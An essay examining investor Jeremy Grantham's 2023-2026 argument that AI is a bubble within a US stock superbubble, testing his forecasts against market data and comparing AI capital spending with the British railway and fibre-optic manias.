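# Jeremy Grantham's 2023 argument that AI is a bubble within the superbubble

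## The superbubble and Grantham's forecast of January 2023

Jeremy Grantham is a British investor who co-founded the Boston investment firm GMO (Grantham, Mayo, Van Otterloo) in 1977. From mid-2023 he argued that excitement about artificial intelligence (AI) had interrupted the collapse of an already overpriced US stock market, and in March 2024 he described the AI boom as "a bubble within a bubble". He had been warning clients about the outer bubble since January 2021, before the AI boom, and in January 2023 he published a forecast, with figures and probabilities, of how far US shares still had to fall.

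Grantham's standing rests on how GMO handled earlier bubbles. Grantham (2023) recalled that the firm sold all its Japanese shares in the late 1980s, sold most of its US growth stocks in 1998 and 1999, and took extreme measures to cut risk in 2007, before the housing crash. He also has a reputation as a permanent pessimist. Advisor Perspectives (2025) called him a "longtime Wall Street doomsayer" whose forecasts had occasionally come before major selloffs but had more recently missed. According to InvestmentNews' *Grantham has an even scarier prediction than his crash call*, doubters think he warns too often to be taken seriously, and GMO's preference for cheap "value" shares had cost its clients money. Grantham (2022) answered the "permabear" label by pointing to his bullish letters, including one from March 2009, the month the market bottomed, that urged frightened clients to buy. He later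 used the label in the title of his 2026 book, *The Making of a Permabear*.

### Two-sigma bubbles and superbubbles

GMO identifies bubbles with a statistical rule. It takes an asset's price over many decades, adjusts it for inflation, and fits a long-term trend. It then calculates the standard deviation (sigma), which measures how far the price usually strays from that trend. When the price is two standard deviations above trend, GMO calls it a bubble, whatever reasons investors give for paying it.

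If prices were normally distributed around their trend, about 2.3% of observations, or one in 44, would lie more than two standard deviations above it. In his GMO letter *Let The Wild Rumpus Begin* (20 January 2022), Grantham translated this into once every 44 years and put the real frequency at once every 35. He took the difference as a sign that investors get carried away. This is weak evidence, since a century would contain two or three such events at either rate, and he conceded that the choice of two standard deviations is arbitrary.

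The forecast depends more on what happened after prices crossed the two-sigma line. GMO went through every asset class with usable history and found more than 300 two-sigma moves. Over 90% went back to the old trend. Almost 10% did not, for decades at least, and Grantham calls these paradigm shifts. They include commodities such as oil, whose trend price had been about $23 in today's money for 70 years before it moved up for good, and real estate in places where zoning made land scarce. A very few were stock markets in developing economies, and *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026) gives India as an example. In the stock markets of developed countries, he found that every two-sigma bubble in a hundred years eventually fell all the way back to the trend that existed before it formed.

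That finding sets no time limit for the return to trend. The trend itself rises each year with growth and inflation, so a price can return to it partly by staying flat. The two-sigma line is also little help in choosing when to sell. By Grantham's estimate, the US market crossed it in the summer of 2020 and then kept rising for more than a year.

In the same January 2022 letter, Grantham defined a superbubble as a deviation of three sigma or more. He wrote that coin tosses would produce one about once in 100 trials, but on a normal curve the figure is about one in 740. The corrected figure makes real markets look even wilder than he claimed. It also suggests that the normal curve describes them badly, in which case the number of sigmas is a poor guide to how rare an event is.

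Grantham counted five earlier superbubbles: US stocks in 1929 and 2000, US housing in 2006, and Japanese stocks and Japanese land, both in 1989. All five had fallen back to trend. He calculated that the US stock market became the sixth in late 2021. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, then stood at nearly 4,700, 88% above its trend value of about 2,500.

Besides high prices, Grantham looked for behaviour he had seen at earlier market tops. The first sign was a final acceleration, in which prices rise two or three times as fast as in the rest of the boom. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had gained 58% between the end of 2019 and February 2021. In 1929 and 2000, the riskiest shares had begun to sink after the acceleration while the largest companies kept rising, and the same thing had been happening since February 2021. He also cited two examples of craziness: dogecoin, a cryptocurrency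 that began as a joke and rose nearly 300-fold, and the car-rental company Avis, whose shares tripled in a day after it talked of buying electric cars. He thought houses and bonds were overpriced as well, and that commodities were becoming so. He estimated that Americans would lose about $35 trillion on paper if valuations went even two-thirds of the way back to normal.

### The fall of 2022

The market began to fall at about the time he wrote. According to figures he later gave in *Valuing AI*, the S&P 500 fell 25% in the 2022 bear market, growth stocks fell 35%, and the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) lost almost half their value.

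Stock prices rallied in the summer of 2022. In his letter of 31 August, *Entering the Superbubble's Final Act*, Grantham argued that the rally did not mean the bear market was over. He proposed that a superbubble breaks in stages. First, some setback makes investors doubt that perfect conditions will last, and prices drop. A rally follows, because a share that recently sold for $100 looks cheap at $60. Then the economy and company profits weaken, and the market falls to its final low. Since June, the 2022 rally had recovered 58% of the S&P 500's losses. The equivalent rallies had recovered 55% in 1930, 59% in 1973 and, for the Nasdaq, 60% in 2000. "Every historical parallel suggests that the worst is yet to come," Grantham wrote. He acknowledged that if the bear market was already over, the parallels with the earlier superbubbles "would be completely broken".

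In this letter, Grantham lowered the threshold for a superbubble to 2.5 sigma, from three in January. He also included the US market of 1972 as an "honorary member", although its price had reached only two sigma, because it later fell 62% after inflation.

### The letter of January 2023

In *After a Timeout, Back to the Meat Grinder!*, published on 24 January 2023, Grantham considered the easy part of his forecast done. US stocks had lost over $10 trillion of the $17 trillion he had thought they might lose. He argued that investors at the height of a bubble assume nearly perfect conditions will continue forever, so almost any disappointment can start the fall, and that this one would have started without the war in Ukraine or the surge in inflation. He was much less certain about what would come next, which depended on how badly the economy and profits deteriorated.

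Grantham's central estimate of the S&P 500's trend value at the end of 2023 was about 3,200. The index had finished 2022 at about 3,840, so it would have to fall 16.7% to reach trend by then. He assumed 4% inflation, which makes the real decline 20% (0.833 / 1.04 = 0.80). The index had already lost about a quarter of its real value in 2022, so a further real fall of 20% would leave it at 60% of its value at the beginning of that year. This gives his figure of a 40% real decline. A modest overshoot below trend would bring the total to 45% or 50%, slightly milder than usual after such extremes.

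The rest of the forecast depends on the trend value, which Grantham had put at about 2,500 twelve months earlier. His own inflation figures, 8% for 2022 and 4% for 2023, raise that to about 2,800. To reach 3,200, the trend would have had to grow another 14% in two years on top of inflation, yet he expected the US economy to grow about 1.5% a year. He had probably re-estimated the trend as well. He now described the market of late 2021 as more than 70% overpriced, where his earlier numbers imply 88%. He did not show the calculations behind this large change. With a trend value near 2,900, the index would have had to fall about 25% in 2023 to reach it.

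Grantham put the odds at 3 to 1 that the index would reach trend and spend at least some time below it "this year or next". That is a probability of 75%, with a deadline at the end of 2024, and it makes the forecast unusually easy to check. (Three years later, in *Valuing AI*, he acknowledged that the market had still not gone back to trend.)

Grantham saw more room for the market to fall below his central estimate than to rise above it. If something in the financial system broke and the world fell into a severe recession, the market could halve from its January level of roughly 4,000 to just under 2,000, about 37% below trend. Grantham added that nobody should rule this out, because it was a far smaller deviation than the 70% overpricing of 2021. The comparison makes his argument look a little stronger than it is, because a percentage above trend is not equivalent to the same percentage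 below it. The price was about 1.7 times trend at the top, and trend would be 1.6 times the price at 2,000, so the two deviations are nearly the same size proportionally.

### Why the fall might come late

Much of the letter concerns timing. Grantham expected a pause, and his favourite reason was the presidential cycle. He argued that voters respond to the job market in the six months before an election, so governments stimulate the economy 12 to 18 months earlier, and share prices react much more strongly than employment does. Since 1932, the seven months from 1 October of a president's second year to 30 April of the third had produced as much return as the other 41 months of the four-year term. In January 2023 the market was in the middle of that window. Grantham put the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at less than one in a million. That figure is too low if anyone picked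 the window after looking at the returns, and there had been only about 23 presidential terms.

Other conditions also suggested a delay. The labour market was strong, inflation seemed to be easing, and China was reopening after its lockdowns. Households still held a little under half of the $2–3 trillion in extra savings they had built up during the pandemic, though by some estimates the money would run out around the middle of 2023.

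The yield curve was evidence against all this. Lenders normally want a higher interest rate for ten years than for three months. When the ten-year rate on US government debt drops below the three-month rate, investors are in effect betting that rates will be cut. This had happened eight times in the previous 50 years, a recession had followed each time, and no recession had occurred without it. By January 2023 it had happened again. Grantham expected a recession to begin in six to twelve months.

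Across all bear markets, the market reaches its low an average of seven or eight months after a recession starts. Grantham thought it a mistake to mix ordinary bear markets with the aftermath of great bubbles, when the low had taken longer to arrive. He also warned investors against counting on the first cut in interest rates to support prices, because most of the fall came after that cut in three of the four great US bubbles.

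| Bubble | From start of recession to market low | First rate cut | Fall in US stocks after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Years | December 1929 | 79%, to June 1932 |
| 1972 | 11 months | December 1974 | None; the low was in October 1974 |
| 2000 | 19 months | December 2000 | 41%, to October 2002 |
| 2006 (housing) | 15 months | September 2007 | 55%, to March 2009 |

Grantham allowed a year from the start of the recession and concluded that the final low could come "well into 2024". On his own dates, it would fall between July 2024 and January 2025, close to his deadline for reaching trend. The whole sequence also depends on a recession to start it.

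Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were by now also predicting recession and lower earnings, and Grantham admitted he was "rather rattled as a contrarian" that so many others agreed with him.

### Cowen's objection

Four bubbles are a small sample, and the economist Tyler Cowen had already pressed Grantham on this. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jeremy Grantham on Investing in Green Tech* (2022), recorded the day after the August letter came out, Cowen asked why anyone should be confident about a superbubble based on three or four earlier ones, and whether Grantham knew something in theory that other people did not. Grantham agreed that the cases were few and said that "you have to live with that". He said that markets reflect human behaviour, and that once in a long while good years and rising euphoria bring people to a flashpoint at which they buy without regard to value. The previous three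 episodes resembled one another and nothing else, he said, and he was willing to bet on the fourth.

Grantham returned to the question in the second appendix of the January 2023 letter, evidently because he thought it needed a better answer. He counted six past bubbles: US stocks in 1929, 1972 and 2000, US housing, and Japanese stocks and land. GMO had acted successfully on fewer. He added that a single case is sometimes enough, such as the meteorite that wiped out most life on Earth some 60 million years ago. He anticipated the objection that meteorites obey physical laws, and replied that human nature presumably does not change either. His fallback argument was that tripling the price of an asset divides its future returns by three.

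Grantham's count of six is too high by his own definitions. In August he had written that 1972 was an ordinary bubble by price, and he had included it largely because of the crash that followed, so it cannot be evidence that superbubbles end in crashes. Japanese stocks and land peaked in the same year, which makes them closer to one event than two. That leaves four separate episodes, and only two of them, 1929 and 2000, were in US stocks.

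Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much confidence so few cases justify. If something has happened on all of *n* occasions and nothing else is known, the chance that it happens next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That is 88% for six cases, 83% for four, and 75% for two. Cowen's objection is therefore weaker than it first seems, and odds of 3 to 1 are not outlandish. But these percentages are for a return to trend at some point. Grantham's odds were for a return within two years, and the history he cites provides much less evidence about that.

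His appeal to GMO's record has a similar weakness, since he lists the occasions when the firm was right. His appeal to human nature leaves out everything else that moves share prices, including governments, whose responses he had called unpredictable in August. GMO's larger study would have been better support for his argument. It covered 300 cases and found no exceptions in developed stock markets, although he never said how many of the 300 came from those markets.

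The arithmetic is the soundest part of the reply. An asset that pays $6 a year yields 6% to someone who buys it for $100 and 2% to someone who pays $300, so people who buy at very high prices should expect poor returns. This doesn't mean that prices will crash, because returns would also be poor if prices stayed flat for a decade. The calculation also assumes that the payments stay at $6. A technology that raised company profits enough would make the higher price reasonable.

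### No mention of AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nearly two months before Grantham published the letter, but he does not mention ChatGPT or AI in it. He discusses Ukraine, Covid, fertiliser, lithium, falling birth rates and the Australian housing market. He cites Alphabet, Amazon and Meta as fallen "wonder companies of the past decade" whose shares would have to rise between 70% and 150% to regain their peaks.

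Searches of GMO's online library turn up no other paper by Grantham from 2023. This is not conclusive, because GMO's site map lists that year's papers by month, without titles. The next two papers that the searches find are both from March 2024. *Sustainability or Bust* (Grantham, 2024) is about the limits that natural resources set to growth, and *The Great Paradox of the U.S. Market!* (Grantham, 2024) brings AI into his written argument. He had already discussed AI, along with climate change and bursting bubbles, in an interview broadcast on 30 June 2023 (WealthTrack, 2023).

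## How AI entered the argument, from the 2023 interviews to the letter of March 2024

By the middle of 2023 US shares were rising again, and Grantham had to fit the rise into his forecast. According to Business Insider's *The 'superbubble' in stocks and housing will burst* (2023), the S&P 500 had gained 16% since January and the Nasdaq 32%. Microsoft was up more than 40%, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, was up 190%.

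Grantham discussed this in his interview of 30 June on WealthTrack, a US television programme. He thought the market was behaving as he expected, up to a point. In each of the great US bubbles, which he listed here as 1929, 2000 and 2021, a sharp fall had led to a strong rally: 42% in 1929, 25% in 2001 and now about 20%. But in the excerpt printed in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Jeremy Grantham*, he was "a little bit disturbed" by a "mini-bubble" in AI. He thought it might be quick and strong enough to change the last stage of the collapse.

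When the interviewer asked whether this was a rally within a bear market, Grantham said he thought so, but with less confidence than before. He had raised his probability that the bubble was deflating in the typical way to 85%, which he called "ridiculously high", and had since lowered it to about 70%. Pringle (2023), in *Legendary investor Jeremy Grantham says the stock market has a 70% chance*, reported that he lowered it because of technologies like ChatGPT. On this account, AI had doubled his estimate of the chance that he was wrong, from 15% to about 30%. The headlines turned his figure into a 70% chance of a crash, but he gave no date or price level, so it is much harder to check than the odds of 3 to 1 he had given in January.

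He did not cut the odds further because he expected the effects of AI to come too late. He said opinions of the technology ranged from a parrot that learns by trial and error to something that would double productivity. He guessed that the bubble had "a year or two" to lose air, along with a fairly traditional recession and lower profit margins, before AI's real effects arrived. But share prices respond to what investors expect, so AI could hold up the market years before it raised productivity. Grantham made much the same point in March 2024, when he wrote that investors price most of a new technology's long-term potential into shares immediately.

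He gave The Wall Street Journal a similar account around the beginning of July. In the remarks that Business Insider quoted, he said the superbubble had been losing air in the traditional way "right up to this recent rally", and now a completely different bubble had "jumped up on a fairly narrow front". He thought AI could support the wider market for another couple of quarters, until about the end of 2023. At this point he dated the interruption of the superbubble's deflation to the 2023 rally, but he later moved it back to the release of ChatGPT.

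GMO had a financial stake in the outcome because it had bet against expensive growth stocks and bought very cheap ones. Ben Inker, its co-head of asset allocation, told the Journal that the downturn would be a "wonderful, generational opportunity to make money". The GMO strategy based most directly on this bet lost about 3% in the first half of the year, according to ThinkAdvisor's *GMO's Grantham Says Rising Rates Will Crush Economy* (2023).

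### "Too little, too late"

In August, Grantham told David Rubenstein of Bloomberg that economic stimulus had also interfered with the bubble's deflation, alongside speculation on AI. "Everything and its dog seems to have intruded," he said. He linked the stimulus to the 2024 presidential election.

He also turned from share prices to the economy, saying that AI was very important but "perhaps too little, too late to save us from a recession". Business Insider's *Jeremy Grantham sounds the alarm on stocks, recession, inflation, and interest rates* (2023) reports that he thought the fall in technology shares that began in 2021 was probably too great a drag on the economy, and that higher interest rates were slowly depressing the property market. He expected a recession running "perhaps deep into next year", with share prices falling alongside it. Asked when it would begin, he said it "may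 start in 2023", as Business Insider's *Jeremy Grantham warns the AI boom won't stop a recession* (2023) reported in September. His argument about technology shares was already out of date, because the Nasdaq had risen 34% since January and recovered much of its 2022 loss.

On 12 September, Grantham discussed the state of the bubble, AI and the odds of a US recession within 18 months in *Are we in a new bull market*, published by the Australian investment site Livewire Markets. He also thought the world had less than an even chance of avoiding a social, economic, environmental and financial crisis. In December he was still warning of a superbubble. Edwards (2023) reports in *Jeremy Grantham wants you to check your optimism about the stock market* that Grantham blamed investors' failure to see it on human optimism, short-sightedness and Wall Street's interest in good news.

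The recession did not come in 2023. When ThinkAdvisor (2024) asked for his predictions for the new year, Grantham said the negatives he had been talking about for a year or two were still coming. He forecast at least a mild recession, disappointing profits and a tough year for shares.

### The letter of March 2024

Grantham put the argument into writing in *The Great Paradox of the U.S. Market!*, which begins with the market as a whole. The Shiller P/E, which divides the stock index's price by its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, stood at 34 on 1 March. Grantham placed that in the top 1% of past readings. Profits were also near record levels. He called this "double jeopardy" because a share's price is the company's earnings multiplied by what investors will pay for each dollar of earnings, and both can fall. If each fell by a quarter, the price would fall by 44%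 (0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56).

He added that no sustained rally had ever started from a Shiller P/E of 34, except in Japan in the 18 months to 1989 and in US technology shares in 1998 and 1999, and both of those rallies ended in crashes. This record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the market had rarely been that expensive. He also saw a contradiction between prices that reflected near-perfect conditions and a world with two wars, a damaged climate and shrinking workforces.

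Only three paragraphs of the March 2024 letter, under the heading "Bubbles and AI", deal with AI. Grantham wrote that the market had shown the classic signs of a peak in 2021, and that it fell by more in the first half of 2022 than in any first half since 1939. (Before adjusting for inflation, the fall in the first half of 1970 was slightly larger.) The launch of ChatGPT, which he dated to December 2022, then "rudely interrupted" the pattern by making the public aware of a technology he considered at least as powerful as the internet. Earlier technologies of that importance had produced a bubble and a crash before they transformed the economy, and he expected AI to do the same.

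He then admitted that a bubble within a bubble, even one confined to a handful of stocks, was "totally unprecedented", so "looking at history books may have its limits". This was awkward because his confidence in January 2023 had come almost entirely from historical precedent. He had precedents for a technology bubble that bursts and for a superbubble that collapses, but none for a technology bubble that starts halfway through a superbubble's collapse. By March 2024 the S&P 500 stood above its peak of January 2022. Grantham treated this as a pause in the old pattern, but by the test he had set in August 2022 it looked more like the end of the pattern.

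The section makes three predictions:

- The AI bubble "will at least temporarily deflate". Grantham called this his best guess.
- The deflation will "probably facilitate a more normal ending to the original bubble".
- The after-effects of higher interest rates, and of the speculation of 2020–2021 and of the months since November 2023, will "eventually end in a recession". He considered this likely.

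None of the three predictions has a date, a size or a probability. A moderate fall in AI shares followed by a recovery would be enough to make the first come true, and every economy eventually has a recession. The January 2023 forecast gave a price level, odds and a deadline. The new forecast is more modest, as it should be if the situation has no precedent, but it gives an investor much less to act on. Some analysts did not accept that the handful of stocks was overpriced. Quartz reported that JPMorgan's analysts considered the Magnificent Seven undervalued and thought they could outperform other shares.

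### Whether ChatGPT ended the fall of 2022

The dates do not fit Grantham's account. The S&P 500 reached its low on 12 October 2022, closing at 3,577. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks later, on 30 November, and by the close that day the index had recovered 14%, to 4,080. More than a third of that gain came on 10 November, when the index rose 5.5% after the US government reported lower inflation than investors had expected. In December, the first full month after the release, the index fell about 6%. Six of the Magnificent Seven also fell, including Tesla, which lost more than a third of its value.

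Grantham has been imprecise about these dates. In the WealthTrack interview, he associated ChatGPT with "October and November". In a May 2026 podcast, Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, he accepted his interviewer's suggestion of October, which would put the release in the same month as the market's low. *Legendary investor says the AI boom masks a deeper crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Magnificent Seven lifted the market "the day after Chat came out".

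The market had stopped falling before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot have ended the fall. But Grantham's theory allows for rallies, and a weaker version of the claim is still possible: without AI, the rally of late 2022 would have failed, as earlier ones had, and the market would have fallen again in 2023.

The best evidence for this version is how few companies produced the gains. In *The Bigger the New Idea, the More the Market Becomes Overpriced*, a 2024 episode of Morningstar's podcast The Long View, Grantham said that after ChatGPT appeared the Magnificent Seven made all of the market's gain "plus a little", while other shares drifted lower for ten months. The broader market joined in only after that. His account is roughly right for the average company. The equal-weighted S&P 500, which counts every company the same, was a few percent lower at the end of October 2023 than at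 the start of the year.

Over 2023 as a whole, the seven accounted for a smaller share of the index's gain, a little over three-fifths. They made up about a fifth of the index in January and, weighted by size, gained about 75% over the year, which contributed 15 percentage points of the index's 24% rise. The other companies contributed the remaining 9 points, mostly in November and December.

AI was not behind all of the seven's gains either. Part of the gains made up for losses in 2022, which Grantham has variously put at 40% and almost half, and a share that has halved must double to get back to its old price. Meta's recovery in early 2023 also owed a great deal to cost cuts. Enthusiasm for AI was growing by the spring, and Pringle reported that the phrase "artificial intelligence" came up 50 times on Microsoft's April earnings call. The clearest effect on prices came on 25 May, when Nvidia's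 shares jumped 24% after the company forecast far higher chip sales than analysts had expected. The day before, the S&P 500 was less than 1% above its level on the day of ChatGPT's release almost six months earlier, so AI had at most kept the index level over that period.

Better economic news explains much of the rest. By September, as Business Insider noted, inflation was cooling, unemployment had held at under 4%, and second-quarter growth had beaten expectations. The Federal Reserve's economists had predicted in March that there would be a mild recession, but dropped the prediction in July, according to *Legendary investor Jeremy Grantham warns a recession is coming* (Daniel, 2023). Lower inflation made further interest rate rises less likely, and a growing economy supported profits. Both help shares in general, but AI is the more convincing explanation for why the seven did so much better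 than other shares.

In his letter of January 2023, before AI entered his argument, Grantham already expected a pause in the market's decline for political and economic reasons. When The Long View asked him in 2024 about the signs of a coming recession, he attributed the delay to the extra $3 trillion from the US government's pandemic stimulus, which people had spent slowly and which could have extended the cycle by a year or two. He did not mention AI in that answer.

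### The claim that AI prevented a recession

By May 2026 Grantham saw AI as the main reason the US had avoided a recession. He said on the Excess Returns podcast that companies had increased their capital spending on AI (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) so much that it appeared to account for all of the growth in US GDP. Without it, he argued, growth would have been close to zero, and the stagnant economy and falling market would have damaged what the economist John Maynard Keynes called "animal spirits", the confidence that makes businesses invest. He guessed that this would have led to a minor US recession in 2023 and that the market would have fallen "another 25%".

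Grantham has also given other figures. In February 2024, according to Zhitong's *Are US stock prices outrageously high* (2024), he said that shares had been due to fall another 20% or 30% before AI interrupted the decline. In an April 2026 podcast, according to the translation in Wallstreetcn's *Value Investing Legend Grantham* (2026), he said that they could have fallen 40%, with a deep recession. The market figures are compatible if 40% is the whole fall from the peak, because a further loss of 25% after the 25% lost in 2022 makes a total loss of 44%. The recession forecasts differ, since he had earlier described a minor one, though the translation may be at fault.

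The spending figures do not support the claim for 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Blood in the streets'*, gives the planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 as $725 billion, roughly 2% of US GDP. In 2023 they spent about $150 billion, or half a percent of GDP, including spending on warehouses and ordinary computing as well as AI. They had spent about the same in 2022. Spending adds to growth only when it rises, so theirs contributed almost nothing to the economy's growth of nearly 3% in 2023. Grantham seems to have attributed the spending boom of later years to 2023, when it had barely begun.

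AI could still have helped the economy through share prices, by making shareholders richer and executives more confident. Grantham offers no estimate of this effect. Many others also predicted a recession that failed to arrive. Daniel pointed out in August 2023 that leading Wall Street forecasters, investors and former Fed officials had been predicting one for nearly two years. They had probably overestimated the damage that higher interest rates would do, which would explain the error without any effect from AI.

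Without a recession, it is hard to infer a further 25% fall from the behaviour of the Magnificent Seven. If their shares had gained nothing in 2023 and the other companies had performed as they did, the S&P 500 would still have risen about 9%. Some of the late rally in those other companies may have come from enthusiasm for AI spreading through the market, as Grantham believes. But even at the end of October, before most of that rally, the average company in the index was down only a few percent for the year.

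## The comparison with the railway and internet manias

Grantham bases his forecast that the AI bubble will deflate on what happened to investors in canals, railways, cars, radio and the internet. In each case, he argues, investors put more money into an obviously important invention than it could return, and share prices crashed before the technology changed the world.

Grantham agrees with investors who say AI will transform the economy. In *Jeremy Grantham on long-term investing in a short-term market*, a MoneyWeek interview of July 2026, Van Sickle quotes him as calling AI "clearly better than anything else other than the railroads". He argues that this makes the bubble larger, because everybody can see the invention's value and wants to own part of it. He told Benz and Lefkovitz (2024), in *How to Spot a Market Bubble*, that the more important an idea is, the closer history comes to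 guaranteeing a crash.

In his March 2024 letter, Grantham used Amazon as his main example. Its shares rose 21-fold from the beginning of 1998 to their 1999 peak, then fell 92% by 2002. Someone who invested $100 at the start had $2,100 at the peak and $168 at the bottom, still a 68% gain. Someone who invested $100 at the peak had $8 at the bottom and didn't break even until 2009, after the price had risen 12.5-fold. Both were right about the company, but their results differed because of the price they paid. Amazon was also one of the winners, and Grantham guesses that 80% of the internet stocks of 1999 ceased to exist.

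### The British railway mania

Edward Chancellor, a financial historian who helped write Grantham's 2026 book, supplied most of the historical evidence in the second half of Grantham's *Valuing AI*. He discussed ten features that the investor Alasdair Nairn found in past technology manias. These features include extravagant but plausible claims, easy credit, a rush of new companies, too much capital, fraud and a final shakeout.

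Chancellor's main case is the British railway mania of the 1840s, when railway investment peaked at about 7% of national income. The figure comes from Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, whose *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) puts railway investment in 1847 at £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP. That was more than twice Britain's military spending. Nearly all of the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

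Odlyzko worked out what these people must have been expecting. They planned to have between £200 million and £400 million invested by about the end of 1850, and they hoped for dividends of 10%. If running costs took a third of revenue, the railways needed revenue equal to 15% of their capital, or £30–60 million a year. In 1845 they took in £6 million. Revenue therefore had to grow between five and ten times in about five years. (Chancellor gives the lower figure, applies it to passenger numbers as well, and credits it to an observer of the time. In Odlyzko's study the calculation is his own and concerns revenue.)

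| Year | Miles open | Capital invested | Annual revenue | Revenue as share of capital | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | £88.5m | £6.1m | 6.9% | £2,499 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | £204.4m | £9.8m | 4.8% | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £245.8m | £12.7m | 5.2% | £1,918 |
| 1852 | 7,336 | £268.7m | £15.0m | 5.6% | £2,045 |

Railway revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, while the British economy did not grow. But the capital invested in the railways almost tripled. If running costs took 42% of revenue, as a survey of the time estimated, profits in 1850 were about 3% of capital, which investors could have earned on government bonds.

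Railway shares fell by more than 65% in the second half of the 1840s, according to Chancellor. Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that her shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which had once reached £120, were down to £20. The optimists were right about the technology but some 70 years too early. They expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1851, and Britain had about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s.

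In the mid-1830s, British investors put about half as much into railways as they would in the 1840s, and share prices collapsed in 1837. Construction continued, prices recovered, and railway revenue grew roughly tenfold over about six years. People who held their shares did better than the market. Odlyzko (2010), in *This Time Is Different*, uses the episode to counter claims that bubbles are easy to detect. It is a problem for Grantham because the boom, crash and transformation followed the pattern he describes, yet patient investors made money. It also helps explain the 1840s mania, since investors had recently seen people who doubted railways proved wrong.

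### Fibre-optic cable and the "factor of eight"

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies spent on the order of $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States. They justified the spending by saying that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic had grown that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996, but Odlyzko and a colleague at AT&T Labs found that growth had since slowed to a doubling about once a year.

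Chancellor writes that the industry exaggerated annual growth "by a factor of eight", but the correct factor is about six. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year, whereas actual traffic only doubled. Eight would be right for traffic that doubled every three months. This error matters little compared with the effect of compounding. Over five years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 300,000-fold, compared with 32-fold for traffic that doubles every year. Companies that built for anything like the higher figure could not have filled their cables.

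The surplus capacity lasted for years and bankrupted many of the companies, including WorldCom. The Nasdaq lost nearly 80% of its value. Odlyzko considers the fibre investors' mistake far more glaring than that of the railway investors, because a very simple calculation would have exposed it.

### How investors lose when a technology succeeds

A railway or a cable costs a great deal to build and much less to run. Once it is built, charging any price above the running cost is better for the owner than leaving it idle. A company with the only line on a route can charge enough to recover what it spent on construction. If two rivals build alongside it, each company gains by undercutting the others, so prices fall too low to repay the construction and customers benefit.

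The first British railways had no competition and made large profits. By the end of the mania, there were three lines between London and Peterborough and three between Leeds and Manchester. Grantham often cites eight between Manchester and Liverpool, though he adds that some were only planned. The York and North Midland had paid a 10% dividend before the boom, and the committee that later examined its finances blamed competing lines and unprofitable branches for its later troubles. Some of the waste was permanent. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, reports the economic historian Mark Casson's finding that a planned network could have served Britain on the eve of the First World War with 25% to 35% less track and cost.

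Chancellor argues that the largest AI spenders cannot avoid repeating this, because each fears that holding back would let a rival win. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, has said that the risk of investing too little is "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. Even if that is true for each company, together they can still overbuild.

In 2026 Grantham added an argument about competition. Each of the Magnificent Seven used to dominate its own market, such as online retail for Amazon or electric cars for Tesla. According to MoneyWeek's summary of the July interview, he believes they are now all chasing the same prize, with other companies close behind. "There can only be one," he said. He expects a vicious fight in which the companies make little money and their shares "get crushed". He also thinks the businesses that use AI will not keep the gains. He told Van Sickle that GMO's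 first computer gave it an advantage for a year or two, until every competitor had one and it became a cost of doing business.

Grantham overstates the case when he treats all seven companies as competitors in AI. Chancellor noted in January that Apple was not a highly active participant in the AI race. Also, if only one company survived, its shareholders would profit greatly, so investors in the whole group would lose only if the companies together spent more than the market was worth to the survivor. Grantham does not estimate either the spending or the market's value.

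The results for the third quarter of 2026 give him some support. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that growth in Google's search revenue slowed to 12%, from 19% in the first quarter, amid fears that AI was hurting the business. Shares in its parent, Alphabet, fell almost 13% in a day. But revenue from Google's cloud business more than doubled and revenue from Microsoft's Azure grew 48%, and competitors fighting for survival would not normally all be growing this fast.

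### AI spending and revenue in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of a little over 2% of US GDP in 2026, nearly three times their 2024 level, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. In January, Chancellor cited a projection of 1.6%. Relative to the economy, the four companies are spending about a third as much as British railway investors did in 1847. They are spending well above the fibre builders, whose investment over several years totalled about 1% of one year's GDP.

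Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, thinks the four are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027, but this is not evidence that their shares are safe. Speculation in British railways peaked in late 1845, but construction spending kept rising until 1847 because companies had already committed to it. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September.

The revenue figures have changed faster than the spending. In January, Chancellor put total AI revenue for the year at less than $50 billion. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI alone had annualized revenue of about that much by the end of November. Annualized revenue scales a recent rate up to a full year, so it is not directly comparable with a year's total. OpenAI's had also hardly changed in two months, but it was still about four times the $12 billion that Chancellor gave as the company's projected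 revenue for 2025. British railway revenue never grew by more than about 23% in a year between 1845 and 1850.

Odlyzko's method for the railways gives a rough idea of how much revenue AI needs. According to figures Fitzgerald quotes, Google put about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure investment into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into data centres, which last seven to 40 years. Suppose the four companies' combined spending of about $730 billion has the same mix and a data centre lasts 20 years. The assets bought in 2026 would then lose about $92 billion of value a year. The 10% return that railway investors wanted would add $73 billion. The companies would therefore need about $165 billion a year from the 2026 investment alone, after paying for electricity and staff.

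The answer depends on how long the chips last. Chancellor says that in 2020 Google and Microsoft assumed their servers would last three years, and that they have since doubled that estimate. If the chips last three years, the requirement rises to nearly $245 billion. Railway track lasted for decades, so later owners could profit from it, whereas most AI equipment will be obsolete well before 2040.

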